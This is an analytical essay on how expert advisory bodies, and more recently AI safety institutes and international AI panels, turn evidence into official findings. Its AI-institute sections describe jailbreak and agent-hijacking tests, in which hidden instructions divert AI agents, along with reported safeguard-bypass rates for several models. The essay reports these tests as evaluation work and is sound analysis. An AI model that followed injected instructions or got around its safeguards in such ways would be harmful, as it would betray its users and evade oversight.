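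One good reason for secrecy is that members can float a bad idea or abandon a position without press coverage. Secrecy also allows a committee to present a single position in its report even when members disagreed. But closed drafting and review cannot guarantee authority, since all three diet reports went through them and had very different outcomes. Critics damaged the 1980 report by revealing what had happened in private.

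Benowitz's *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* reported that a lawsuit in the 1990s might force the Academy to open its committees' proceedings to the public. Congress settled the matter in 1997 with a compromise that requires the Academy to publish the names of committee members and reviewers and to open its evidence-gathering meetings, but still lets committees deliberate and draft in private.

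### Confidential debate at the Dutch Health Council

The Health Council of the Netherlands has advised the Dutch government since 1902. Its committees debate in confidence and usually publish a unanimous report. Wiebe Bijker, Roland Bal and Ruud Hendriks, three scholars of science and technology, studied the council from the inside for *The Paradox of Scientific Authority* (2009). The paradox is that governments rely on scientific advice more than ever while the public defers to scientists less.

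The Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Scientific quality*, attributes its authority to the quality of its reports and describes how it recruits the best national experts from every relevant field. In *Honderd jaar Gezondheidsraad*, Bal, Hendriks and Bijker tested this explanation on case studies and found it incomplete. An accurate summary of the research was not enough to get advice into policy or medical practice. Committees also had to coordinate with the people who would use the advice, by working out what the ministry could act on and how doctors or patients would react.

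Because meetings were confidential, members could talk about politics and then leave most of that discussion out of the report, which readers took as a statement of scientific knowledge. *Beyond the Species Barrier*, an article from the same project on transplanting animal organs into people, argues that even an independent council has to reflect on its political surroundings to produce a serviceable truth. On this account, objectivity is partly a product of a committee's procedures.

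A defender of the Council can say that its members consider politics so that their advice will be usable, without letting it alter the evidence. Outsiders can't check this, because a unanimous report looks the same whether the evidence convinced every member or the last dissenter gave up. The researchers could look further because the Council gave them access, but that access is also a reason for some caution about their largely favourable picture. Collins (2010), in *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy*, notes that Dutch officials invited the researchers to observe, and that Queen Beatrix eventually received their account.

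### British ministers and mad cow disease

The British response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is the best-documented failure. Vets identified the fatal cattle brain disease in 1986, and two years later the government asked a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood whether it threatened people. The group reported in 1989 that a danger to people was most unlikely, but that if its assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers repeated the reassurance for years and usually left out the warning.

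Political considerations had also influenced the report before ministers received it. Southwood later said the group had considered asking for a ban on the riskiest offal in all human food, but dropped the idea because it expected the agriculture ministry to refuse. The ministry announced such a ban a few months after the report. Readers could not have known that the report's advice was mild because of a guess about how the ministry would respond.

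A permanent body, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), took over in 1990 and endorsed the government's assurance that beef was safe to eat. Its first chairman, David Tyrrell, later told the official inquiry that the members had believed the offal ban was working. According to the Farmers Weekly article *Government ‘misled’ scientists over BSE controls*, the controls "were often ignored", and the committee did not realise this until 1995. The committee had based its scientific opinion on an assumption about slaughterhouses that the ministry was better placed to check than any member was.

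In March 1996 SEAC told ministers that BSE had probably infected people, and recommended that meat plants remove the bones from older cattle before selling the beef. Ministers accepted this at once, but within two weeks they had to ban meat from those animals altogether because shops and customers would not accept it. Experts on brain disease were not the right people to judge what the public would tolerate, but the government habitually followed their advice. *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will* (Kerr, 1998) states that successive governments had accepted all of SEAC's advice.

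The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the ministry had understated uncertainties raised by its own advisers. It also concluded that governments should not normally ask a committee to choose between policies when the choice depends on matters outside the members' expertise. In the Commons debate on the report, one speaker said that ministers and officials had been "over-reliant on scientific advisory committees for policy advice" (Hansard, 2001).

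The boundary was also blurred in the BSE case, and the result was a disaster, which appears to contradict Jasanoff. However, the head of the EPA publicly chose a number and had to defend it, and the air committee argued over the documents in open session. SEAC met in private, and ministers presented its advice as the reason for their policy. Negotiation may be safe only when somebody is clearly responsible for the final decision, though two cases from different countries are weak support for a general rule.

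New rules on advice had begun to appear before Phillips reported. In March 1997 the chief scientific adviser, Robert May, published the first British guidelines on using science in policy (Hansard, 1997). He asked departments to consult widely and to be open about how they interpreted the advice. A revision followed in 2000, and then a code of practice for advisory committees in December 2001. The UK Parliament's *Science in Policy* (2003) explains that committees should have clear terms of reference, so that nobody asks them to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from the agriculture ministry in 2000, draws the same line. Its *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees* limit its committees to assessing risk and overseeing science, and exclude "decisions about risk management".

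The code was voluntary. By mid-2003, 84 of perhaps 100 to 200 bodies followed it, and the government had not reviewed whether it made a difference. The current version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), is still guidance. It allows ministers to attend meetings as observers if the minutes detail what they contributed. Chairs must record disagreements that members cannot resolve, and departments should not make announcements on a committee's advice without clearance from its chair and members. The aim is to keep a record of contact between advisers and politicians rather than to prevent it. The code applies to committees and councils, so it does not cover the AI Security Institute, which is neither.

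### Techniques to look for

Researchers mostly chose these cases because the committee was prestigious or the dispute was famous. No one compared similar committees that drafted in public and in private, so the studies cannot show that a technique caused a committee's success. They also say little about the many committees whose advice nobody contested. A better design exists: *There Is No One Truth*, a study of German COVID-19 committees, began with a systematic search for such bodies before its authors interviewed anyone. The older studies are more useful as a guide to what advisers and officials do, and each technique leaves traces that an outsider can look for:

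- Naming a question technical. Whoever does this gives experts the right to answer it, as British ministers did when they let SEAC settle what to do about older cattle. Look for "acceptable", "safe" or "adequate" in a finding with no account of who set the standard.
- Splitting a question. The EPA's advisers judged the evidence and the range of limits, and the head of the agency picked the number. Look at where the split falls, and whether the experts' half leaves the politician a real choice.
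- Closed drafting. Members bargain in private, and the public sees only the final text, often a unanimous one. Look for published drafts, reviewers' comments and recorded dissent.
- Controlled release. The body or its sponsor decides what comes out, when and in whose words, as when the Academy withheld its vitamin report or ministers repeated Southwood's reassurance without the warning. Look for gaps between the full finding and the version that politicians quote, and for reports that never appeared.

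## How AI safety institutes turn model tests into official findings

AI safety institutes publish enough about their methods for an outsider to look for these traces in their reports. Outsiders can follow, for example, the whole evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

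CAISI's main finding was that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model overall available at the time. To reach this finding, CAISI's staff had to decide which dangers to test for, which tasks and rival models to use, how hard to test the model, and how confidently to state the result. Test scores could help with these decisions, but the staff also had to use their own judgment.

### Choosing the risks and getting access

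Governments usually have a say in which dangers an institute tests for. CAISI, which had been renamed by October 2026, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". AISI, its British counterpart, tests for similar risks, but according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) it also tests how models behave when acting autonomously and how they influence people.

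Findings are easier to defend when institutes focus on risks they can demonstrate. But some risks that could be very serious are hard to demonstrate in advance, such as loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. When institutes decide whether to assign scarce testers to a danger they can measure well or to one they can barely measure, they have to weigh how bad each would be and how useful a weak measurement is.

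The testers then need access to the model. For GLM-5.2 this was easy, because CAISI could download it from a public website and run it on its own servers without asking Z.ai. To compare GLM-5.2 with closed American models, CAISI used versions of those models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI depends on its voluntary agreements with the developers.

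Access also affects what the public learns. The models that CAISI has evaluated in public reports since September 2025 come from Chinese developers, with American models included for comparison. This is because President Trump, in his AI Action Plan, directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and because nobody needs permission to test a model that is free to download. Even so, readers of these reports learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

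### Choosing tasks and comparison models

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's abilities with nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores on four of them, given as percentages, show how much the choice of task matters. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are closed models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
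|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws in browser software into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 | Advanced high school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

An evaluator who used only the mathematics problems would conclude that Z.ai had caught up with the leading American companies, but one who used only ExploitBench would find that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as well as its rivals.

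CAISI combines the benchmarks into one score using an approach inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The calculation estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

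On this scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance of solving a task would have about a 64% chance if it gained 100 points, and about a 91% chance if it gained 400. Once somebody has chosen the tasks, the rest is arithmetic. The overall score therefore depends partly on whether they included more mathematics problems or more cyberattacks, a choice that can't be made by arithmetic.

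CAISI then expresses the score as a delay by finding an American model of similar ability and checking when it came out. GLM-5.2's overall score was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its score for cyber tasks alone was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the overall delay at about eight months. The delay differs for each ability, so someone has to choose which figure to put first.

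The choice of comparison models depends on what the reader wants to know. A politician worried about competition with China will want the best Chinese model compared with the best American one. A comparison with models that attackers could already download is more useful to a hospital's security manager, because it shows how much easier an attack has become. The British AI Security Institute wanted to measure the gap in cyber capability between open-weight models and the frontier, so it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered candidates for the leading open-weight model when they came out.

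In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the most capable American models and with GLM-5.2. One test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. It looks weak next to the American models, which reached step 28.5, but it got further than GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11.

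### Elicitation and scoring

Elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model, can change the result considerably. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also notes that its scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and the amount of text it lets a model process.

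An institute's own reports can also differ slightly. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its July report, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3, published about two weeks later, gives the same model 24%. A change in the set-up may explain this. The difference is too small to affect either report's conclusions, but it is larger than the 0.9-point error CAISI reported for its July figure.

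Testers can always try harder, so they have to decide when to stop. They may miss a dangerous ability if they stop early, but months of testing may uncover one that no real attacker would have the patience to find. The right amount of effort depends on who the attackers are and, as in Rudner's argument about inductive risk, on how serious each mistake would be.

CAISI's tests of agent hijacking show that a model's result can depend on how hard testers look for attacks that work. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to get an AI agent to follow them instead of its user's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, so it could have reported a perfect score if it had stopped there. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed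 American ones.

Scoring involves further choices. To test GLM-5.2's safeguards against cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose and tried them alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals). Other AI models graded the answers. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

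For sensitive biology questions, CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed but wrong answer could therefore count against a model as much as a dangerous one. This is a cautious way to test safeguards, and it means CAISI doesn't have to compile a set of correct answers. However, it does not measure how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

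CAISI's safeguard tests did not include a version of GLM-5.2 retrained to stop refusing, although people who download an open-weight model can retrain it this way. CAISI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Wording and release

The summary of the GLM-5.2 report describes the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". It mentions the attack-building tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused, but leaves the malicious requests, which it mostly did refuse, for a later section. CAISI could have reversed the order without changing any results. Its choice makes sense if it judged that a skilled attacker would ask for something closer to the attack-building tasks.

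The summary of the Kimi K3 assessment has a similar emphasis, but is more reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI first say that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the most recent leading models. They report only in the detailed results that it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. From this they conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. This finding probably matters more to the owner of a small company than the comparison with leading models. The two bodies add that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm.

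The two institutes also had to decide when to publish. They released the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 came out and four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for making it downloadable. They called the results preliminary. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. More testing would have reduced the uncertainty but left defenders less time to prepare.

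UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had shared the results mainly with government and AI companies. The institute published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

The UK government announced this report in optimistic terms. Its press release said that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made", but added in the same sentence that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The government could have led with the vulnerability and mentioned the progress afterwards. But it did include the warning, unlike the ministers who repeated Southwood's reassurance about BSE without its caveat.

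### Measuring without giving a verdict

The institutes argue that a measurement can be useful even if nobody attaches a verdict to it. When the British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator and would not certify any AI system as safe. The government says the institute's trends report is meant to cut through hype and misinformation with a "clear, authoritative picture" of what the most advanced systems can do.

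The GLM-5.2 report is good evidence for this defence. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested this with PortBench, which it had built and kept private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well below the 60% that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had scored in an earlier evaluation. A company choosing a coding tool or an official tracking Chinese progress could use this result without accepting CAISI's opinion about whether the model was safe.

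CAISI also published a good deal of information that others can use to dispute its findings. The report describes the benchmarks, settings and model versions, and includes the developer's claims next to CAISI's own results. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, so they would have to trust CAISI that the tasks were fair. This is a drawback of keeping the answers secret, although publishing them would soon make the tests useless.

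NIST is also inviting public comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft practices for measuring uplift. This lets critics object to a method before anyone knows which company will do badly under it. The Red Book identifies the same advantage in writing down assumptions in advance.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The defence is harder to apply to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had become popular around the world. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

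The difference in security was much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Other evaluators would probably still have found a large gap if they had chosen different requests or graded the answers more leniently.

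CAISI's evaluation did not include DeepSeek's new V3.2 model, as Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out, though such gaps are hard to avoid in a fast-moving field. The cost comparison was also narrow. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This shows that a cheaper American option existed, but not that American models were cheaper in general.

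CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, this happened in both English and Chinese, which suggests that the cause was the models themselves rather than the language of the question.

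To make such a measurement, someone has to list the narratives, decide which are misleading and decide when a model has repeated one. Some of this is ordinary fact-checking, since a government's claim about a historical event may be false. But "misleading" also covers true statements that leave out something important, and people with different politics will disagree about what is important.

The choice of government also matters, because a test that looks only for Chinese state narratives cannot show whether American models repeat the claims of other governments, including their own. A school in Brazil choosing between a Chinese and an American model would want to know whether each repeats either government's claims. The American government had a legitimate reason to ask the narrower question, because the Action Plan assigned CAISI to look for foreign influence from "adversaries' AI systems".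 Elected politicians chose the problem, as Don K. Price would have wanted, but the results are useful mainly to people who share their concern.

In November 2025, CAISI used a related measure for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model. This time it tested the models in four languages and reported a "CCP alignment score". In a description of the results, CAISI treated agreement with about 26% of the party's talking points as a sign of how "censored" the model was. But repeating a government's claims is different from refusing to discuss a subject, and a reader may object to one more than the other. The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 has no section on state narratives.

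NIST released the DeepSeek findings with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CAISI had written that the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is not enough to support a conclusion about all foreign AI.

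Lutnick was entitled to argue for this view, but his statement appears near the top of NIST's announcement, before the detailed findings, and presents a political conclusion as something the tests had shown. A reader who distrusts Lutnick may also distrust the jailbreak results, although they are among the strongest in the evaluation. Even if CAISI's staff gave no verdict themselves, they could not stop the head of their department from adding one.

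### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

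Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to limit the model's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, so it is clear who issued the directive but much less clear who made the finding. The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relied on Anthropic's description, in which the only stated basis was "national security authorities". Outsiders could not look up who had tested the safeguards, how often the bypass worked or what an attacker could gain from it. CAISI tests models for the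 same department, but this does not prove that its staff made or endorsed the finding.

A safeguard bypass alone would not have set Fable 5 apart, because AISI had already found one for every system it had tested. To justify acting against a particular model, an official would have to argue that its safeguards were unusually easy to bypass or that the abilities they restricted were unusually dangerous.

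The Commerce Department may have had a good argument, because a weak safeguard is a bigger problem on a model that is very good at building attacks. In CAISI's July report, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. The department also had a reason to keep the bypass method secret, since publishing it would help attackers. But it could have named the testers and given a success rate without explaining how the bypass worked.

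Even a well-supported finding would not have determined the remedy. An American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one, so a ban on foreign nationals did not follow directly from a flaw in the safeguards. The department could also have asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards, or to switch off the affected functions while it repaired them. The choice required weighing the danger from foreign users against the harm to customers who had done nothing wrong, and the government did not explain publicly how it did this. Anthropic later resumed releasing models in both series, and announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

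In September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In its most recent model evaluation, published on 17 September, CAISI had found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

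Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its safeguards are better. Attacks that fail in one company's tests may succeed in someone else's. But Fasano and colleagues gave their names, a success rate and a comparison, so Z.ai or an independent tester could try to disprove their result. Nobody outside the government could do this with an unpublished finding about Fable 5.

The American testers may soon work more closely with the people who make such decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce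 Department and said the center's leadership needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

Jasanoff's study of the clean air committee suggests that closeness between advisers and officials can help, because advisers learn what officials need to know and officials learn what the evidence can support. However, that committee consisted of outside experts who discussed the agency's documents in public. CAISSI's leaders are government employees and may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses their superiors.

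## Writing an assessment that does not recommend

The two international panels review research that includes work on what governments and companies could do about AI's risks. They therefore have to write about policy without telling governments which policy to choose. This makes it harder for them to judge where assessment ends and recommendation begins than it is for a tester who can report a score.

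### From facts to recommendations

An adviser can stop at four points on the way from evidence to advice. Suppose a government asks about a powerful open-weight model:

| Stopping point | What the adviser might write |
|---|---|
| Facts only | People who download the model can remove its safeguards. |
| Facts with options | The government could require tests before release, pay for better cyber defences or leave the matter to developers. |
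| Options with consequences | Compulsory tests would give defenders time to prepare, but they would delay useful research and would not bind foreign developers. |
| Recommendation | The government should require tests before release. |

An adviser can state facts, list options, describe consequences or recommend a policy, and each approach is open to criticism. Facts alone may not help a minister who already knows about the problem and wants to know what to do. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, warns that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments can produce findings that are irrelevant to policymakers. A list of options influences the decision, because ministers may never consider an option that the adviser left out. An adviser who describes consequences has to decide which ones matter, including whether to count delayed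 research. An adviser who recommends a policy has weighed those consequences on behalf of people who may have different priorities.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can play in politics. Each has its own weakness:

- A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in how anyone uses it. This is hardly possible for a panel that governments set up to inform their decisions.
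- A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. Whoever asks the questions then controls what the answers cover.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. The danger is that people will accept the policy because a scientist supports it, although the evidence alone cannot settle the choice.
- An honest broker sets out a range of policies and explains what each would involve, so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. But nobody can list every possible policy, so even an honest broker narrows the choice.

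Pielke accepts open advocacy as normal in a democracy. He worries more about "stealth" advocates, who claim only to report the science while using it to promote a policy.

Pielke argues that a scientific adviser's right role depends on how far people agree about values and how certain the facts are. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in its path wants to survive, so a reliable forecast more or less settles what to do. Research cannot settle a dispute about abortion, because the two sides disagree about what is right. AI policy is closer to the abortion dispute, since people disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and the facts are uncertain as well. By Pielke's reasoning, an AI panel that only answers factual questions will not resolve the main disagreement.

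*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) uses two of these roles to study the evidence in public comments on US AI policy. Issue advocates supply evidence that "narrows the potential solutions", while honest brokers supply evidence that broadens them. Readers can also check whether individual sentences in a panel's report narrow or broaden the potential solutions.

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch went further than Pielke in a 2015 paper on environmental assessments. Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change. He and Kowarsch argued that nobody can properly judge a goal without knowing what it would take to reach it. For example, a government may support a strict limit on global warming until it learns that one way of meeting the limit would use farmland to grow fuel. It might then choose another method, or a different limit.

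Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want assessors to work like mapmakers. Assessors would identify the disputed goals and values, then describe several complete policy pathways. Each pathway would include a goal, the means of reaching it, the likely side effects and the values behind it. Governments could then revise their goals and ask for new pathways, but the assessors would not say which pathway is best.

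The main objection to mapping policy options is that people tend to choose from the options on the map. The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony raised this problem with climate scenarios that relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century. The technology was largely untested at that scale, but including it in the scenarios made it look realistic. Mapping is also slow because each round requires consultation and modelling, so AI may have changed considerably before assessors finish.

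### The editions of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where the EU, the UN and the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), does not comment on which policies would be appropriate, but it reviews technical methods for reducing risk "that developers can employ and regulators can require". The mention of regulators already goes beyond facts, since it presents compulsory use of these methods as an option for governments.

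The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is meant to be "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". It leaves policymakers to decide how to balance AI's opportunities against its risks, and how cautious to be about risks that remain unclear. It also omits much of what they would need to decide. The 96 contributing experts acknowledged that AI's benefits were "vast" but did not assess them, and they did not discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. They also excluded military uses and the risks of "narrow" AI, which performs only a specific task.

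In November 2025, Bengio (2025) published a shorter update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on how companies, researchers and governments were managing the risks. He wrote that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm, and saw "many opportunities to further strengthen existing safeguard techniques".

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers fewer risks and more policy than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. The 2025 chapter on risk management dealt with technical approaches, and the 2026 chapter also covers laws, company policies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The 2026 edition calls its account of these practices descriptive and puts policy recommendations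 "outside the scope of this work".

A descriptive account can still compare practices. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", because one safeguard may stop a harm that another misses. This is a claim about consequences that evidence could disprove. They also give both sides of international coordination. Without it, companies can move to countries with weaker rules, but it limits national sovereignty and can require long negotiations. A diplomat could use this passage to argue for or against a treaty.

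The 2026 edition therefore comes closer than the interim one to setting out options and their consequences, although the disclaimers have hardly changed. It presents four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These scenarios cover only how the technology might develop. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would also want policy pathways, showing what governments might gain and lose in each scenario by, for instance, licensing developers or relying on voluntary commitments.

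### The evidence dilemma

Both full editions center on the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect. Governments can act early on weak evidence, or wait for strong evidence and perhaps act too late. Acting early risks a false alarm and waiting risks a miss, which are the two errors in the warning formula.

A dilemma should make both errors look serious, but the wording can make one look much worse. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other experts warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". This makes acting too early sound like wasted effort and waiting too long sound like a permanent loss. The experts also noted that students' use of AI to cheat had gone from negligible to widespread within a year, and argued that preparation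 becomes more valuable the faster a risk emerges.

The 2026 wording is more balanced. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may lead to "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and that governments may get stuck with measures that do not work.

The UN Panel's version, by contrast, puts more emphasis on the danger of acting too late. In the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that policymakers need evidence, "but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The Panel later adds that a decision made now would have "insufficient scientific grounding", but does not explain what harm this could do. The report's web page mentions only the danger of being too late.

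Naming the dilemma does not in itself favour precaution, since a government that thinks regulation is expensive can accept that both errors are possible and still decide to wait. But the 2025 edition tilts towards precaution because it tells readers far more about the harm from late warnings than about the harm from false alarms. A false alarm does harm mainly by delaying AI's benefits or causing them to be lost, and those benefits were outside the report's scope. The report openly says that good policy has to consider them too.

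Other researchers think that talk of evidence more often favours delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that demands for better evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They argue that regulators should first make it easier to identify, study and discuss AI risks, and they propose 15 goals for doing so. Stephen Casper was also in the writing group for all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, which describes the same dilemma without recommending a policy, so he made his recommendations in a separate paper.

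The proposal from Casper and colleagues makes the dilemma less severe, because a government does not need strong evidence of harm to justify collecting more evidence. But it does not remove it, because reporting duties take companies time and money, and if a risk emerges very quickly, the new evidence may still arrive too late.

### Twelve sentences from the UN Panel

The UN Panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The Panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula that comes from the General Assembly resolution that created the Panel. The table sorts twelve statements from the report by how far each goes toward recommending a policy. A statement counts as a recommendation if it says that governments ought to do something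 or presents one policy as better than others, regardless of its grammatical form.

| Statement | Page | Stopping point | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "91% of notable AI models originated from the private sector" in 2025 | 16 | Facts only | It is a count, once somebody has decided which models are notable |
| Evidence that governance instruments work in practice "remains thin" | 45 | Facts only | It sums up research and proposes nothing |
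| "Building national and regional AI safety institutes" may help | 19 | Facts with options | It names something governments could do, without ranking it |
| A Global Fund on AI, which the UN Secretary-General proposed, "may help" | 19 | Facts with options | It names one fund and no alternative to it |
| Open-weight models have "a sovereignty advantage", but users can remove their safeguards | 19 | Options with consequences | It gives a benefit and a cost |
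| "Banning all access to generative AI for minors" would block useful applications and not protect adults | 25 | Options with consequences | It gives the drawbacks of a ban but no benefits |
| Rapid international action on shared standards "could mitigate risks" | 34 | Options with consequences | It gives a benefit but no cost |
| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for dialogue | 43 | Recommendation | It praises one venue after listing the faults of others |
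| "A balanced approach" would combine binding law with voluntary measures | 43 | Recommendation | It implies that other approaches are unbalanced |
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | 25 | Recommendation | It tells governments to use the law |
| Agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, "demands action" | 23 | Recommendation | It rules out doing nothing |
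| "The most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems work | 37 | Recommendation | It puts one reform ahead of all others |

These twelve statements are not a random sample, and most of the report describes research, so we can't use the five recommendations among them to estimate how often the Panel makes recommendations. The five do show that the Panel sometimes goes further than its own description of its work allows.

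The sentence about a balanced approach is conditional and lists several instruments, but "balanced", like "safe", is a thick concept that implies approval. A government that wants only voluntary commitments, or only binding law, would probably deny that its policy is unbalanced. The sentence also has little evidence behind it. The Panel reports on the same page that existing instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness", and two pages later that the evidence for them is thin. The Panel could have written that governments can use binding law, voluntary measures or both, and that research has not yet shown which works best.

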